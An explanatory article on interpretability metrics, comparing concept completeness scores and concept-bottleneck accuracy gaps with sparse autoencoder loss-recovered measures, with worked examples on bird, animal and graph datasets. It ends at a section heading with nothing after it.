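# Concept completeness scores and sparse autoencoder loss-recovered metrics: what they measure and whether they can be compared

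## What are these scores trying to measure?

Completeness scores and loss-recovered metrics are meant to measure how much of a neural network's behaviour an explanation captures. Completeness scores come from research on concept explanations, mostly of image classifiers, which use properties a person can name, such as "striped" or "long beak". Loss-recovered metrics come from research on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal state into many learned parts. Both kinds of score usually fall between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the network performs about as well using only what the explanation contains as it does using its full internal state.

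Concept completeness scores and loss-recovered metrics come with different vocabularies but use much the same procedure. Researchers take the numbers that a network computes at some layer, keep only the part that the explanation covers, and compute the output from that part. The score measures how much performance drops. If it barely drops, the discarded part did not matter much for that task.

### A network cut in two

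A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The list a layer produces for a given input is an activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) splits a trained network at a chosen layer into two functions. The first, Φ, maps the input x to the activation vector Φ(x), and the second, h, maps that vector to the output, so the whole network is f(x) = h(Φ(x)). Because h receives only Φ(x), any information about the input that affects the prediction must be in Φ(x).

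That vector can be very long. In VGG-16, an image classifier that Yeh and colleagues use as an example, the fifth convolutional layer outputs 512 numbers at each of 49 positions in the image, or about 25,000 in all. That is too many for a person to read, so an explanation has to be shorter, and shortening usually loses information.

Concepts are one way to shorten it. A concept is a property a person can name, represented in the model by a direction in activation space or by a dedicated output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the standard way to find such a direction. For the concept "striped", you run images with and without stripes through the first half of the network, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activation vectors. The vector perpendicular to the dividing plane is the direction for "striped".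 The inner product of that direction with a new image's activation vector is a single number, the concept score, which is large when the activation vector points in that direction. With ten concepts, each part of the image gets ten scores.

Completeness scores measure how much of a model's accuracy can be reached from the concept scores alone, on a scale where random guessing is 0 and the full model is 1. They address a gap in an older test, TCAV, which checks only whether a small push along a concept's direction raises the network's score for a class. Several concepts can pass that test while the property the network relies on most remains undiscovered.

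### Bottlenecks and side channels

Researchers can also build the concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of named concepts and then predicts the label from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the label. (Yeh and colleagues use f for the whole network.) Their bird example, which has become the field's standard benchmark, uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The model turns a photograph into 112 numbers, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into a species. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can overwrite that number and see how the species prediction changes.

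A bottleneck model is a separately trained network, so there is no original activation to compare it with. Researchers usually compare it with an unrestricted model trained on the same task. The concept-only accuracy gap is the unrestricted model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the bottleneck model, which can use only the concepts.

The bottleneck passes on 112 numbers, which can carry more information than the 112 attributes. This is called leakage, and *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a simple example. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts cannot tell them apart. But a model could give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for every cat, and do the reverse for every dog. The label predictor could then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two numbers.

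In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the human annotations of each bird photograph, without the image. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70%. The gap helps show how much of those models' accuracy could come from information the concept labels don't describe. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, with errors, and an image model can pick up degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label drops. Even so, the gap is large enough that one should not assume the information a bottleneck keeps is what its labels suggest.

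The list of concepts may also be too short for the task. A common remedy is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed dimensions that carry information to the label predictor without passing through the concepts. Havasi and colleagues add a few binary variables, which the model learns for itself, while other designs use a vector of numbers. The literature also calls the side channel a "residual", as Debot and Marra (2025) note in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A side channel often restores accuracy to that of an unrestricted network, but that accuracy may no longer depend on the concepts at all. In the extreme case Debot and Marra describe, one side-channel neuron encodes the label and the predictor relies on that neuron alone.

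Accuracy cannot show this, so both groups compare the model with its side channel on and off. They switch it off by replacing its value with one computed without using the input. Havasi and colleagues estimate the replacement from the named concepts, while Debot and Marra, in the basic version of their method, average over the training data. From this comparison, Havasi and colleagues compute an information completeness score, which divides the information about the label in the concepts by the information about the label in the concepts and input together. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same when the side channel is switched off.

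### Language models and sparse autoencoders

A language model uses the preceding tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its performance is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. Unlike accuracy, which measures only whether the model's top guess was right, cross-entropy also reflects how confident the model was.

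Most language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a vector kept for each token and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, a term unrelated to the "residual" of the bottleneck literature. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. All layers communicate through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to intervene. Replacing it after some layer, at every token, leaves the later layers with only the replacement as input. Replacing an activation inside a layer is less disruptive, because the stream still carries the earlier layers' outputs past that point.

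Single coordinates of the residual stream are poor units of explanation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no axis is special. Neurons inside a layer do have fixed axes, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

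They also use a toy calculation to show why training might produce such neurons. Suppose that four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, that each has its own correct next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the loss is zero a quarter of the time and ln 3 otherwise, which averages about 0.82 nats. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

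Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f(x) is a number that is zero or positive. One dictionary entry, with its activation on a given input, is a latent. The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector: for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Only a few of these should be active on any one token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, get this by minimising the squared difference between the vector and its reconstruction plus a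 penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. Another design keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

A reconstruction score means little without the number of active latents, because a large autoencoder with no limit on that number could copy its input almost perfectly without explaining any of it.

A sparse autoencoder's latents have no names after training, so they are not yet concepts. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a latent and tries to describe what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with bottleneck models, where someone has to choose the concepts before training. Some descriptions fit their latents better than others. Cunningham and colleagues checked such descriptions by having a language model predict a latent's activations from the description and correlating the predictions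 with the real values. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the correlations ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with some personal names mixed in).

To find out how much the reconstruction leaves out, researchers splice it into the model, replacing the original activation during the forward pass and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The loss gap is the cross-entropy of the spliced model minus that of the original, in nats per token. Loss recovered compares this gap with the damage from a much cruder intervention, usually setting the activation to zero. Splicing is a real test because the training objective of these autoencoders includes only the activation vector, not the model's output. Bricken and colleagues list a good result on the loss among their conditions for a useful decomposition, but they write that they "have yet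 to find anything satisfactory" in their search for one easy measure of whether an autoencoder works.

A single model sometimes combines the two traditions. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder as the concept layer of a bottleneck model and names them afterwards. The model reaches 82.8% accuracy on a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds with five latents kept per class. One could compute both an accuracy gap and a reconstruction error for a model like this, but the two would not necessarily agree.

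### Floor and ceiling

A raw drop in performance is hard to interpret by itself. Losing 20 points of accuracy is a disaster on some tasks and tolerable on others. Both traditions therefore rescale, and the general form is

normalised score = (explanation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here "explanation" is the performance reached with only the kept information. The floor is the performance scored as 0, and the ceiling is the performance scored as 1, usually the original model's.

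Suppose a classifier for the 200 bird species is right 80% of the time, and 60% of the time when it has only the concept scores. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so the score is (60 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or about 0.75. If the task is instead to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the accuracies are still 80% and 60%, random guessing is right 50% of the time and the score is (60 − 50) / (80 − 50), or about 0.33. Accuracy drops by 20 points in both cases, so the scores differ only because the floors differ. The formula also works for losses, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. With a floor of 8 nats, a ceiling of 3 and a spliced model at 3.5, the score is 0.9.

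Some numbers in this literature do not have this form. The accuracy gap and the loss gap are plain differences, with no floor. Some normalised numbers do not take the model's output into account. For example, the fraction of variance unexplained divides the squared error of a reconstruction by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation, so its floor is a constant guess and its ceiling is a perfect copy of the activation vector. It gives errors of equal size the same weight, whether or not the later layers depend on the directions in which they occur.

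A score of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing the floor, ceiling and task used to calculate it. It is also unclear whether a 95% completeness score can be compared with 95% loss recovered, since completeness counts correct labels and loss recovered averages log-probabilities over text. The missing 5% may be harmless noise, or it may include an ability that the network rarely needs but cannot do without when it does.

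## How is the completeness of a set of concepts computed?

Yeh and colleagues compute completeness from a trained network f(x) = h(Φ(x)) and a set of concept directions in its activation space. They rebuild the activation vector from the concept scores alone, feed it to the network's unchanged later layers, h, and measure how often the prediction is right. They then rescale this accuracy to get the completeness score.

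### From directions to a score

The calculation starts with the activation vector for each part of an input. In the VGG-16 example, an image has 49 parts, and each vector has 512 numbers. Yeh and colleagues scale these vectors to length 1. The concept vectors also have length 1, so the inner product of an activation vector and a concept vector is the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1.

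They then set every inner product below a threshold β to zero, reasoning that once a value is too low to show that the part resembles the concept, it doesn't matter how low it is. Next, they rescale each part's remaining inner products to form a vector of length 1.

Suppose there are three concepts, β is 0.2, and one image patch has inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3 with them. The threshold leaves (0.6, 0, 0), and rescaling turns this into (1, 0, 0). A patch with inner products of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 gets the same scores. So when only one concept passes the threshold, the scores no longer show how strongly it was present. The 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues leaves out both the threshold and the rescaling, so its completeness score is a slightly different quantity.

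The scores of all the parts together form the vector v(x). With ten concepts and 49 parts, v(x) has 490 numbers, but h takes 25,088 numbers as input. A function g therefore maps the concept scores back into activation space, and the new prediction is h(g(v(x))). Yeh and colleagues train g and keep h frozen. They give two reasons for keeping h instead of training a whole new network from concept scores to labels. The score then takes account of the model's own architecture and weights, and training g alone takes much less computation.

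The completeness score η is

η = (sup_g P[y = the top class of h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = the top class of f(x)] − a_r)

where y is the true label and P is the share of validation examples for which the statement in brackets holds. The supremum, sup_g, is the highest accuracy that any choice of g could reach or approach. The last term, a_r, is the accuracy of random prediction, which puts guessing at 0 (there is more than one way to guess at random, so the value of a_r needs care). If an input has several labels, Yeh and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and use the average accuracy.

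Nobody can search every possible g, so in their experiments Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron, a small, simple neural network, with 500 hidden units. They trained it by gradient descent to give the right label a high probability. A published score is therefore the result for one trained g, and a better g might give a higher score.

### The XOR example

Yeh and colleagues use a toy example to show why a set of concepts needs to be scored as a set. Suppose the input consists of m independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and each flip is a concept. The model outputs their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of the flips are 1 and 0 otherwise.

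With all m concepts, you can work out the output every time, so completeness is 1. If one concept is removed, you can no longer do better than chance. For example, when m is 3 and the two known flips are 1 and 0, the output is 1 if the missing flip is 0, and 0 if it is 1. Both are equally likely, so any guess is right half the time, and the remaining m − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0.

A low score therefore doesn't mean that the concepts in the set are irrelevant, because one missing concept can make all the others useless. For the same reason, completeness doesn't grow steadily as concepts are added. To divide the credit for a score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues define ConceptSHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much a concept raises the completeness score when added to different sets of the other concepts. In the XOR example, all the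 concepts play the same role and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1/m.

### Experiments on shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They train the concept directions together with g to predict the labels, and add a term to the training objective that keeps each concept close to its most similar patches and keeps different concepts apart.

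Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on artificial images where they knew the right answer. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The researchers had each method find five concepts, then showed 20 graduate students the ten patches closest to each concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. The students identified all five relevant shapes with the new method. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method for discovering concepts.

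The image experiment used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, and a classifier with 90% accuracy. The method found 70 concepts, and 53 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. If random guessing is right 2% of the time, a score of 0.9 means the concepts alone give about 81% accuracy. Some of these concepts were backgrounds, such as grass, which mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

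The text experiment used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and a network with 90% accuracy. Each part of a review was a run of ten words. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, or an accuracy of about 88.8% if guessing is right half the time. Two of the concepts were mostly negative in tone and two mostly positive. Their ConceptSHAP values were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to about 0.90, although by definition the total should be 0.97. The approximation used to compute them may explain the difference.

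In both the shape and the animal experiments, the method had the highest completeness of all those tested, but this is less impressive because it was the only one trained for completeness. A further test on the reviews is better evidence that the concepts affect the model's predictions. Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average predicted score, where higher is more positive, was 0.516 before the change. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with phrases from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with phrases from the two positive ones.

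### What a high score leaves open

A high overall score can hide a class that the concepts don't cover at all. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of 50 equally common classes, and the concepts match that accuracy on 49 classes but fail on every example of the last. Their overall accuracy is 88.2%, and with random guessing at 2%, completeness is still 0.98. Yeh and colleagues define a version of the score for single classes, which would reveal the failure.

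The score also compares predictions with the true labels, not with the model's own predictions, so the concept-based version can match the model's accuracy without matching its behaviour. For example, if both are right on 90% of inputs, completeness is 1, but if they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 20% of all inputs.

The score also depends on the choice of g. Suppose that for every class, at least one activation vector makes h predict that class. An unrestricted g could then compute the most likely label from the concept scores and output the activation vector for that label. The frozen h would only convert that vector back into the label, so the score would measure only how well the labels can be predicted from the concept scores. In practice, g has limited capacity, and the score depends partly on that limit because a larger g may capture patterns that a smaller one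 misses.

The definition also allows scores above 1, because g learns from the true labels and h(g(v(x))) can therefore be more accurate than the original network.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem with the labels by replacing them with the model's own predictions. The paper compares this to studying how an applicant's profession affects a loan decision, where it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. The model always agrees with its own predictions, so its accuracy in the denominator is 1.

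They then work out the best accuracy for the simplest case, in which a single concept c(x) is either present (+1) or absent (−1) and the model's prediction h(x) is either yes (+1) or no (−1). (Here h is the whole model.) Their theorem states that

S = ½ + ½ · ( |E[h(x) | c(x) = 1]| · P(c(x) = 1) + |E[h(x) | c(x) = −1]| · P(c(x) = −1) )

where S is the best accuracy before rescaling and E[h(x) | c(x) = 1] is the model's average output when the concept is present. The proof is short. All g can see is whether the concept is present, so the best it can do is choose the model's more common answer in each of the two cases.

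Suppose 20% of images contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of those and for 5% of the rest. The best rule, answering "zebra" only when there are stripes, matches the model on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 94% of images. The formula gives the same result, since the average outputs with and without stripes are 0.8 and −0.9. But if a model answers "zebra" for 5% of all images, even a concept unrelated to its predictions would reach 95%, so S means little without subtracting a suitable floor.

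Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV is closer to measuring whether it is necessary. For example, being a cheetah is sufficient but not necessary for being in the cat family. In this simple case, completeness can be computed by counting, without training g. However, the theorem covers only one yes-or-no concept at a time, and most completeness scores are for sets of concepts with continuous scores.

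### When completeness is just accuracy

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) reports completeness for graph neural networks, which process nodes and the connections between them, but does not use the rescaled score. It sorts the activation vectors of nodes into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. It cites Yeh and colleagues for the completeness score, but defines it as the accuracy of a classifier, such as a decision tree, that predicts the label from the concept. This version has no frozen h, subtracts nothing for random guessing, and does not divide by the model's accuracy, which the paper reports separately.

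The table shows five of their seven datasets. The last column applies Yeh and colleagues' rescaling to the published figures, with a_r set to one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Reported completeness | Model accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 1.01 |
| BA-Community | 8 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| Tree-Cycles | 2 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
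| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 1.17 |

Rescaling lowers the score most for Mutagenicity, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Magister and colleagues write that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, but random guessing would be right half the time. After rescaling, the concepts account for only 58% of the model's advantage over random guessing. On four of the seven datasets, the classifier that used only the concepts was more accurate than the network it was meant to explain.

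The score also depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes, a dataset of artificial graphs, completeness was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen.

Work on graph networks still uses the term. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) reports a completeness of 72.81% for its model's graph-level concepts on Mutagenicity, compared with 74.53% for a competing model, and describes the concepts as a complete set. The paper also compares completeness for node-level concepts directly with the model's accuracy, which suggests that this score is also a plain accuracy. In *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), completeness generally rises from layer to layer but declines slightly on Mutagenicity and REDDIT-BINARY. Comparing layers on the same dataset is safer than comparing datasets, because the number of classes stays the same.

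### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Havasi and colleagues object that a high accuracy-based score doesn't show that the concepts contain all the relevant information in the input. Their information completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where y is the label, c the concepts and x the input. I(y; c) is the mutual information between label and concepts, which is how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the label. One measures that uncertainty by the entropy H(y), so I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c). The denominator is the reduction from knowing the concepts and the input together. Extra knowledge can't increase the uncertainty on average, so C lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the input adds nothing to what the concepts already tell you about the label.

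In the XOR example, both scores are 0 with one concept missing and 1 with the full set, but in other cases they can differ widely. Suppose doctors want to predict whether a patient has a disease, and the only concept is fever, which half the patients have. Half of the feverish patients are certain to have the disease, and the other half have a 60% risk. Among patients without fever, half have a 40% risk and half have none. The full records show each patient's exact risk. With or without the records, the best guess is that feverish patients have the disease and the others don't, which is right 80% of the time. Fever therefore has an accuracy-based completeness of 1 for a perfect model of the records. But fever provides about 0.19 nats of information about the disease and the full records provide about 0.36, so C is 0.54.

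The exact mutual information is usually impossible to compute for real images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate C with a side-channel model. Its label predictor p(y | c, z) uses the concepts and the side channel z, which the model normally computes from the input. To switch the side channel off, they train a second small network with one hidden layer, which learns a distribution q(z | c) that predicts z from the concepts alone. The estimate is

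C ≈ (H(y) − loss with z drawn from q(z | c)) / (H(y) − loss with z computed from x)

where each loss is the average cross-entropy of the label prediction. This has much the same form as loss recovered. For 200 equally common bird species, H(y) is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. If the loss is 0.5 nats with z computed from the photograph and 1.5 nats with z drawn from q, then C is about (5.3 − 1.5) / (5.3 − 0.5), or 0.79.

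The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well these networks learn. If the side channel misses useful information in the photograph, the denominator is too small, so C is too high. If q predicts z poorly, C is too low. Debot and Marra also object that C can be 1 for a model that relies entirely on its side channel, as long as the concepts contain the same information.

Havasi and colleagues tested the completeness score by withholding some of the concepts. In one dataset of hospital records from 17,289 patients, the task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. This score adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severe low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. The 22 concepts were conditions of this kind. As the researchers made more of them available, C rose towards 1.

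The same happened on the bird dataset, CUB, but C reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting the species from the true concepts peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain that an annotation can contain information that the photograph doesn't. For example, the annotated belly colour may identify a species even when the belly is out of view. Such a concept improves accuracy without raising C, because C measures only what is missing relative to the input.

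Researchers call the full set of 112 bird attributes complete partly because of how they prepare the annotations. Havasi and colleagues follow Koh and colleagues in taking a majority vote within each species, so if most ravens are labeled as having black wings, every raven gets that label. As long as no two species have the same 112 values, these annotations identify the species exactly, whatever a particular photograph shows. Saralajew and colleagues used the separate annotations of each photograph instead, which helps explain why even their best classifier usually named the wrong species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also calls the 112-attribute version complete, to distinguish it from a version with fewer concepts. For CUB, "complete" describes the annotations after the majority vote, and a model that predicts those attributes from a photograph may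 still get many wrong.

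## What does the accuracy gap of a concept-only model show?

The concept-only accuracy gap is easier to compute than either completeness score because it is one accuracy minus another. A gap near zero suggests that the concepts contain nearly all the information needed for the task. But the gap depends on which two accuracies you compare, and researchers use at least three different pairs.

Many papers compare a bottleneck model with a separately trained black box, an ordinary network that predicts the label from the image without using concepts. The accuracy gap between them grows if important concepts are missing, but also if the bottleneck model predicts concepts badly or the black box trains better. Another comparison gives a classifier human concept annotations instead of predicted concepts. This removes the effect of errors in predicting the concepts, but the annotations may contain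 information that isn't in the image. Researchers can also compare a side-channel model's accuracy with the side channel on and off. This needs no separate black box, but it measures how much the network uses its side channel, which may be more than the task requires.

### Two short lists of concepts

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report the accuracy of a black box, several bottleneck models and a classifier on true concepts for the same images. They use the bird dataset CUB, with 112 attributes, and AwA2, with 85 attributes and 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. They also cut the lists down to 22 attributes for the birds (CUB-Incomplete) and nine for the animals (AwA2-Incomplete): black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

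The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over training runs. The hard bottleneck rounds each predicted concept to yes or no before passing it on. The concept embedding model represents each concept by 16 numbers. Res-SCBM, the model that Marcou and colleagues propose, adds a side channel of 20 yes-or-no variables.

| Model | CUB | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
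| Black box | 68.60 | 64.77 | 92.93 | 92.50 |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100.00 | 84.91 | 100.00 | 76.20 |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.63 | 47.87 | 92.30 | 68.20 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.50 | 64.77 | 92.63 | 91.87 |
| Res-SCBM | 71.80 | 68.20 | 92.77 | 91.77 |

The hard bottleneck is about as accurate as the black box with the full lists, but with the short lists its accuracy is 16.9 points lower on the birds and 24.3 points lower on the animals.

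Marcou and colleagues don't rescale these accuracies, but the arithmetic is simple. With random guessing as the floor (0.5% for 200 species, 2% for 50 animals) and the black box as the ceiling, the scores are:

- CUB-Incomplete, predicted concepts: (47.87 − 0.5) / (64.77 − 0.5) ≈ 0.74
- CUB-Incomplete, true concepts: (84.91 − 0.5) / (64.77 − 0.5) ≈ 1.31
- AwA2-Incomplete, predicted concepts: (68.20 − 2) / (92.50 − 2) ≈ 0.73
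- AwA2-Incomplete, true concepts: (76.20 − 2) / (92.50 − 2) ≈ 0.82

The two lists look equally complete when the model has to predict the concepts, but when it receives their true values, the bird list scores above 1 and far higher than the animal list.

A score can exceed 1 because the classifier on true concepts receives the annotations instead of the photograph. After the majority vote within each species, every photograph of a species has the same 22 values, which act as a code for the species. A perfect classifier would make errors only where several species share a code, because it could get only one of them right. If all species are equally common, an accuracy of 84.91% means that the 200 species have at least about 170 different codes. The black box has to recognise the species from the pixels, which is harder. The score of 1.31 therefore means that the annotations identify the species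 better than this network can. It does not show that the 22 concepts cover everything the network uses.

The two gaps also have different causes. On AwA2-Incomplete, a model that predicted every concept perfectly would still be 16.3 points below the black box, about two thirds of the current gap, because nine concepts are too few to tell 50 animals apart. On CUB-Incomplete, perfect concept predictions would put the model 20 points above the black box, so the gap exists only because the model gets some concepts wrong.

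The missing bird concepts still matter, because the model with 112 concepts also makes mistakes in predicting them but has no gap. Marcou and colleagues measure concept prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. The average AUC is 0.978 with 112 concepts and 0.970 with 22, so the two models predict individual concepts about equally well. A likely explanation for the gap is that many of the 112 concepts overlap, such as breast colour and the colour of the underparts, so correct predictions can compensate for a wrong one. With 22 concepts, one error is more likely to change the predicted species. The effects of missing and mispredicted concepts therefore interact, and a single subtraction can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

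### The comparison model matters too

The black box in the table is 68.60% accurate on CUB but only 64.77% accurate on CUB-Incomplete, although it never uses the concepts and the photographs are the same. The drop is probably due to its smaller hidden layer on CUB-Incomplete. To match the capacity of their own model, Marcou and colleagues gave the black box 20 more hidden units than there were concepts, so it had 132 on CUB and 42 on CUB-Incomplete. Measured against the 132-unit network, the accuracy gap on CUB-Incomplete would be 20.7 points instead of 16.9.

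A black box is not an upper limit on accuracy either. On CUB, all the concept models in the table are more accurate than the black box. The concept labels may help a network learn from the small training set, which has 4,796 photographs, or about 24 per species. In another experiment with 22 bird concepts, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports 47.61% accuracy for a bottleneck model and 73.31% for a model with 500 additional unnamed units. The bottleneck accuracy is almost the same as in the table, but the gap to this stronger model is 25.7 points.

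The gap also depends on how a bottleneck model gets its concept scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, replaces human annotators and scores how well each image matches each concept's name. The paper compares them with a linear probe, a linear classifier that works directly on the image embedding (the vector that an image network computes for a picture). On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of photograph, the probe reached 91.30% accuracy. With the same image network, the bottleneck reached between 85.56% and 90.12%, depending on which vision-language model supplied the scores, so the gap ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points.

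Some of these models reach a small gap with meaningless concepts. Many recent designs multiply the image embedding f(x) by a matrix W_c to get the concept scores, then multiply the scores by a second matrix W_f to get the label. The result, W_f W_c f(x), is a linear function of the embedding, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. If there are at least as many concepts as dimensions in the embedding, W_f can usually undo the effect of W_c, so the model can do anything a linear probe on the embedding can do.

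Tapli and colleagues tested this with random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Linear bottlenecks built on these concepts still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 correctly. The researchers then added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, so that the two matrices no longer collapsed into one. This model's accuracy was 85.47% with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower, or roughly 60%, with irrelevant ones. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

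### How leakage closes the gap

Irrelevant concepts can still improve a model's accuracy because their predicted scores leak information about the image. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show that this can happen even when no image contains any of the concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and used only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They trained one network to predict these concepts, without using the odd-or-even labels, then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy, while the true concept labels would allow only 50%.

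The predicted probabilities still varied from image to image, although the answer never did. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images differ most, at −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. A concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it contains some information about where the image lies relative to the others.

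Another of their experiments shows how this affects the accuracy gap. They drew three independent random numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but the bottleneck included only two of them. If both of those signs are positive, the answer is yes, and if both are negative, it is no. If they differ, the answer depends only on the third sign.

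The highest possible AUC using only the two true concepts is 0.875. Half of the "yes" cases have two positive known numbers and rank above every "no" case, so they score 1. The other half rank above half of the "no" cases and tie with the rest. A tie counts as half, so these cases score 0.75, and the average of the two scores is 0.875. A bottleneck trained on the concepts and the task together reached an AUC of 0.999.

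It did so by storing the missing concept in the other two. Either concept's value alone predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for independent concepts. This bottleneck would have almost no accuracy gap relative to a model with all three concepts, even though it lacked one of them. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept, but the concept did not reliably end up there, and the named concepts still leaked.

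One check for leakage is to round the predicted concepts to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial datasets whose concepts are designed to be uninformative about the label. The model was highly accurate with concept probabilities, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 when the concepts were rounded, as it should with uninformative concepts.

The results for CUB-Incomplete show a similar contrast. The hard bottleneck is 16.9 points less accurate than the black box, while the concept embedding model has no gap. Both use the same incomplete list of 22 concepts, but the embedding model represents each concept with 16 numbers.

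Rounding is only a partial solution. A probability of 0.6 may express uncertainty about a blurred wing, which rounding discards. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images. A long enough list of yes-or-no answers can identify an image even if none of them helps a person understand it.

### Is leakage always harmful?

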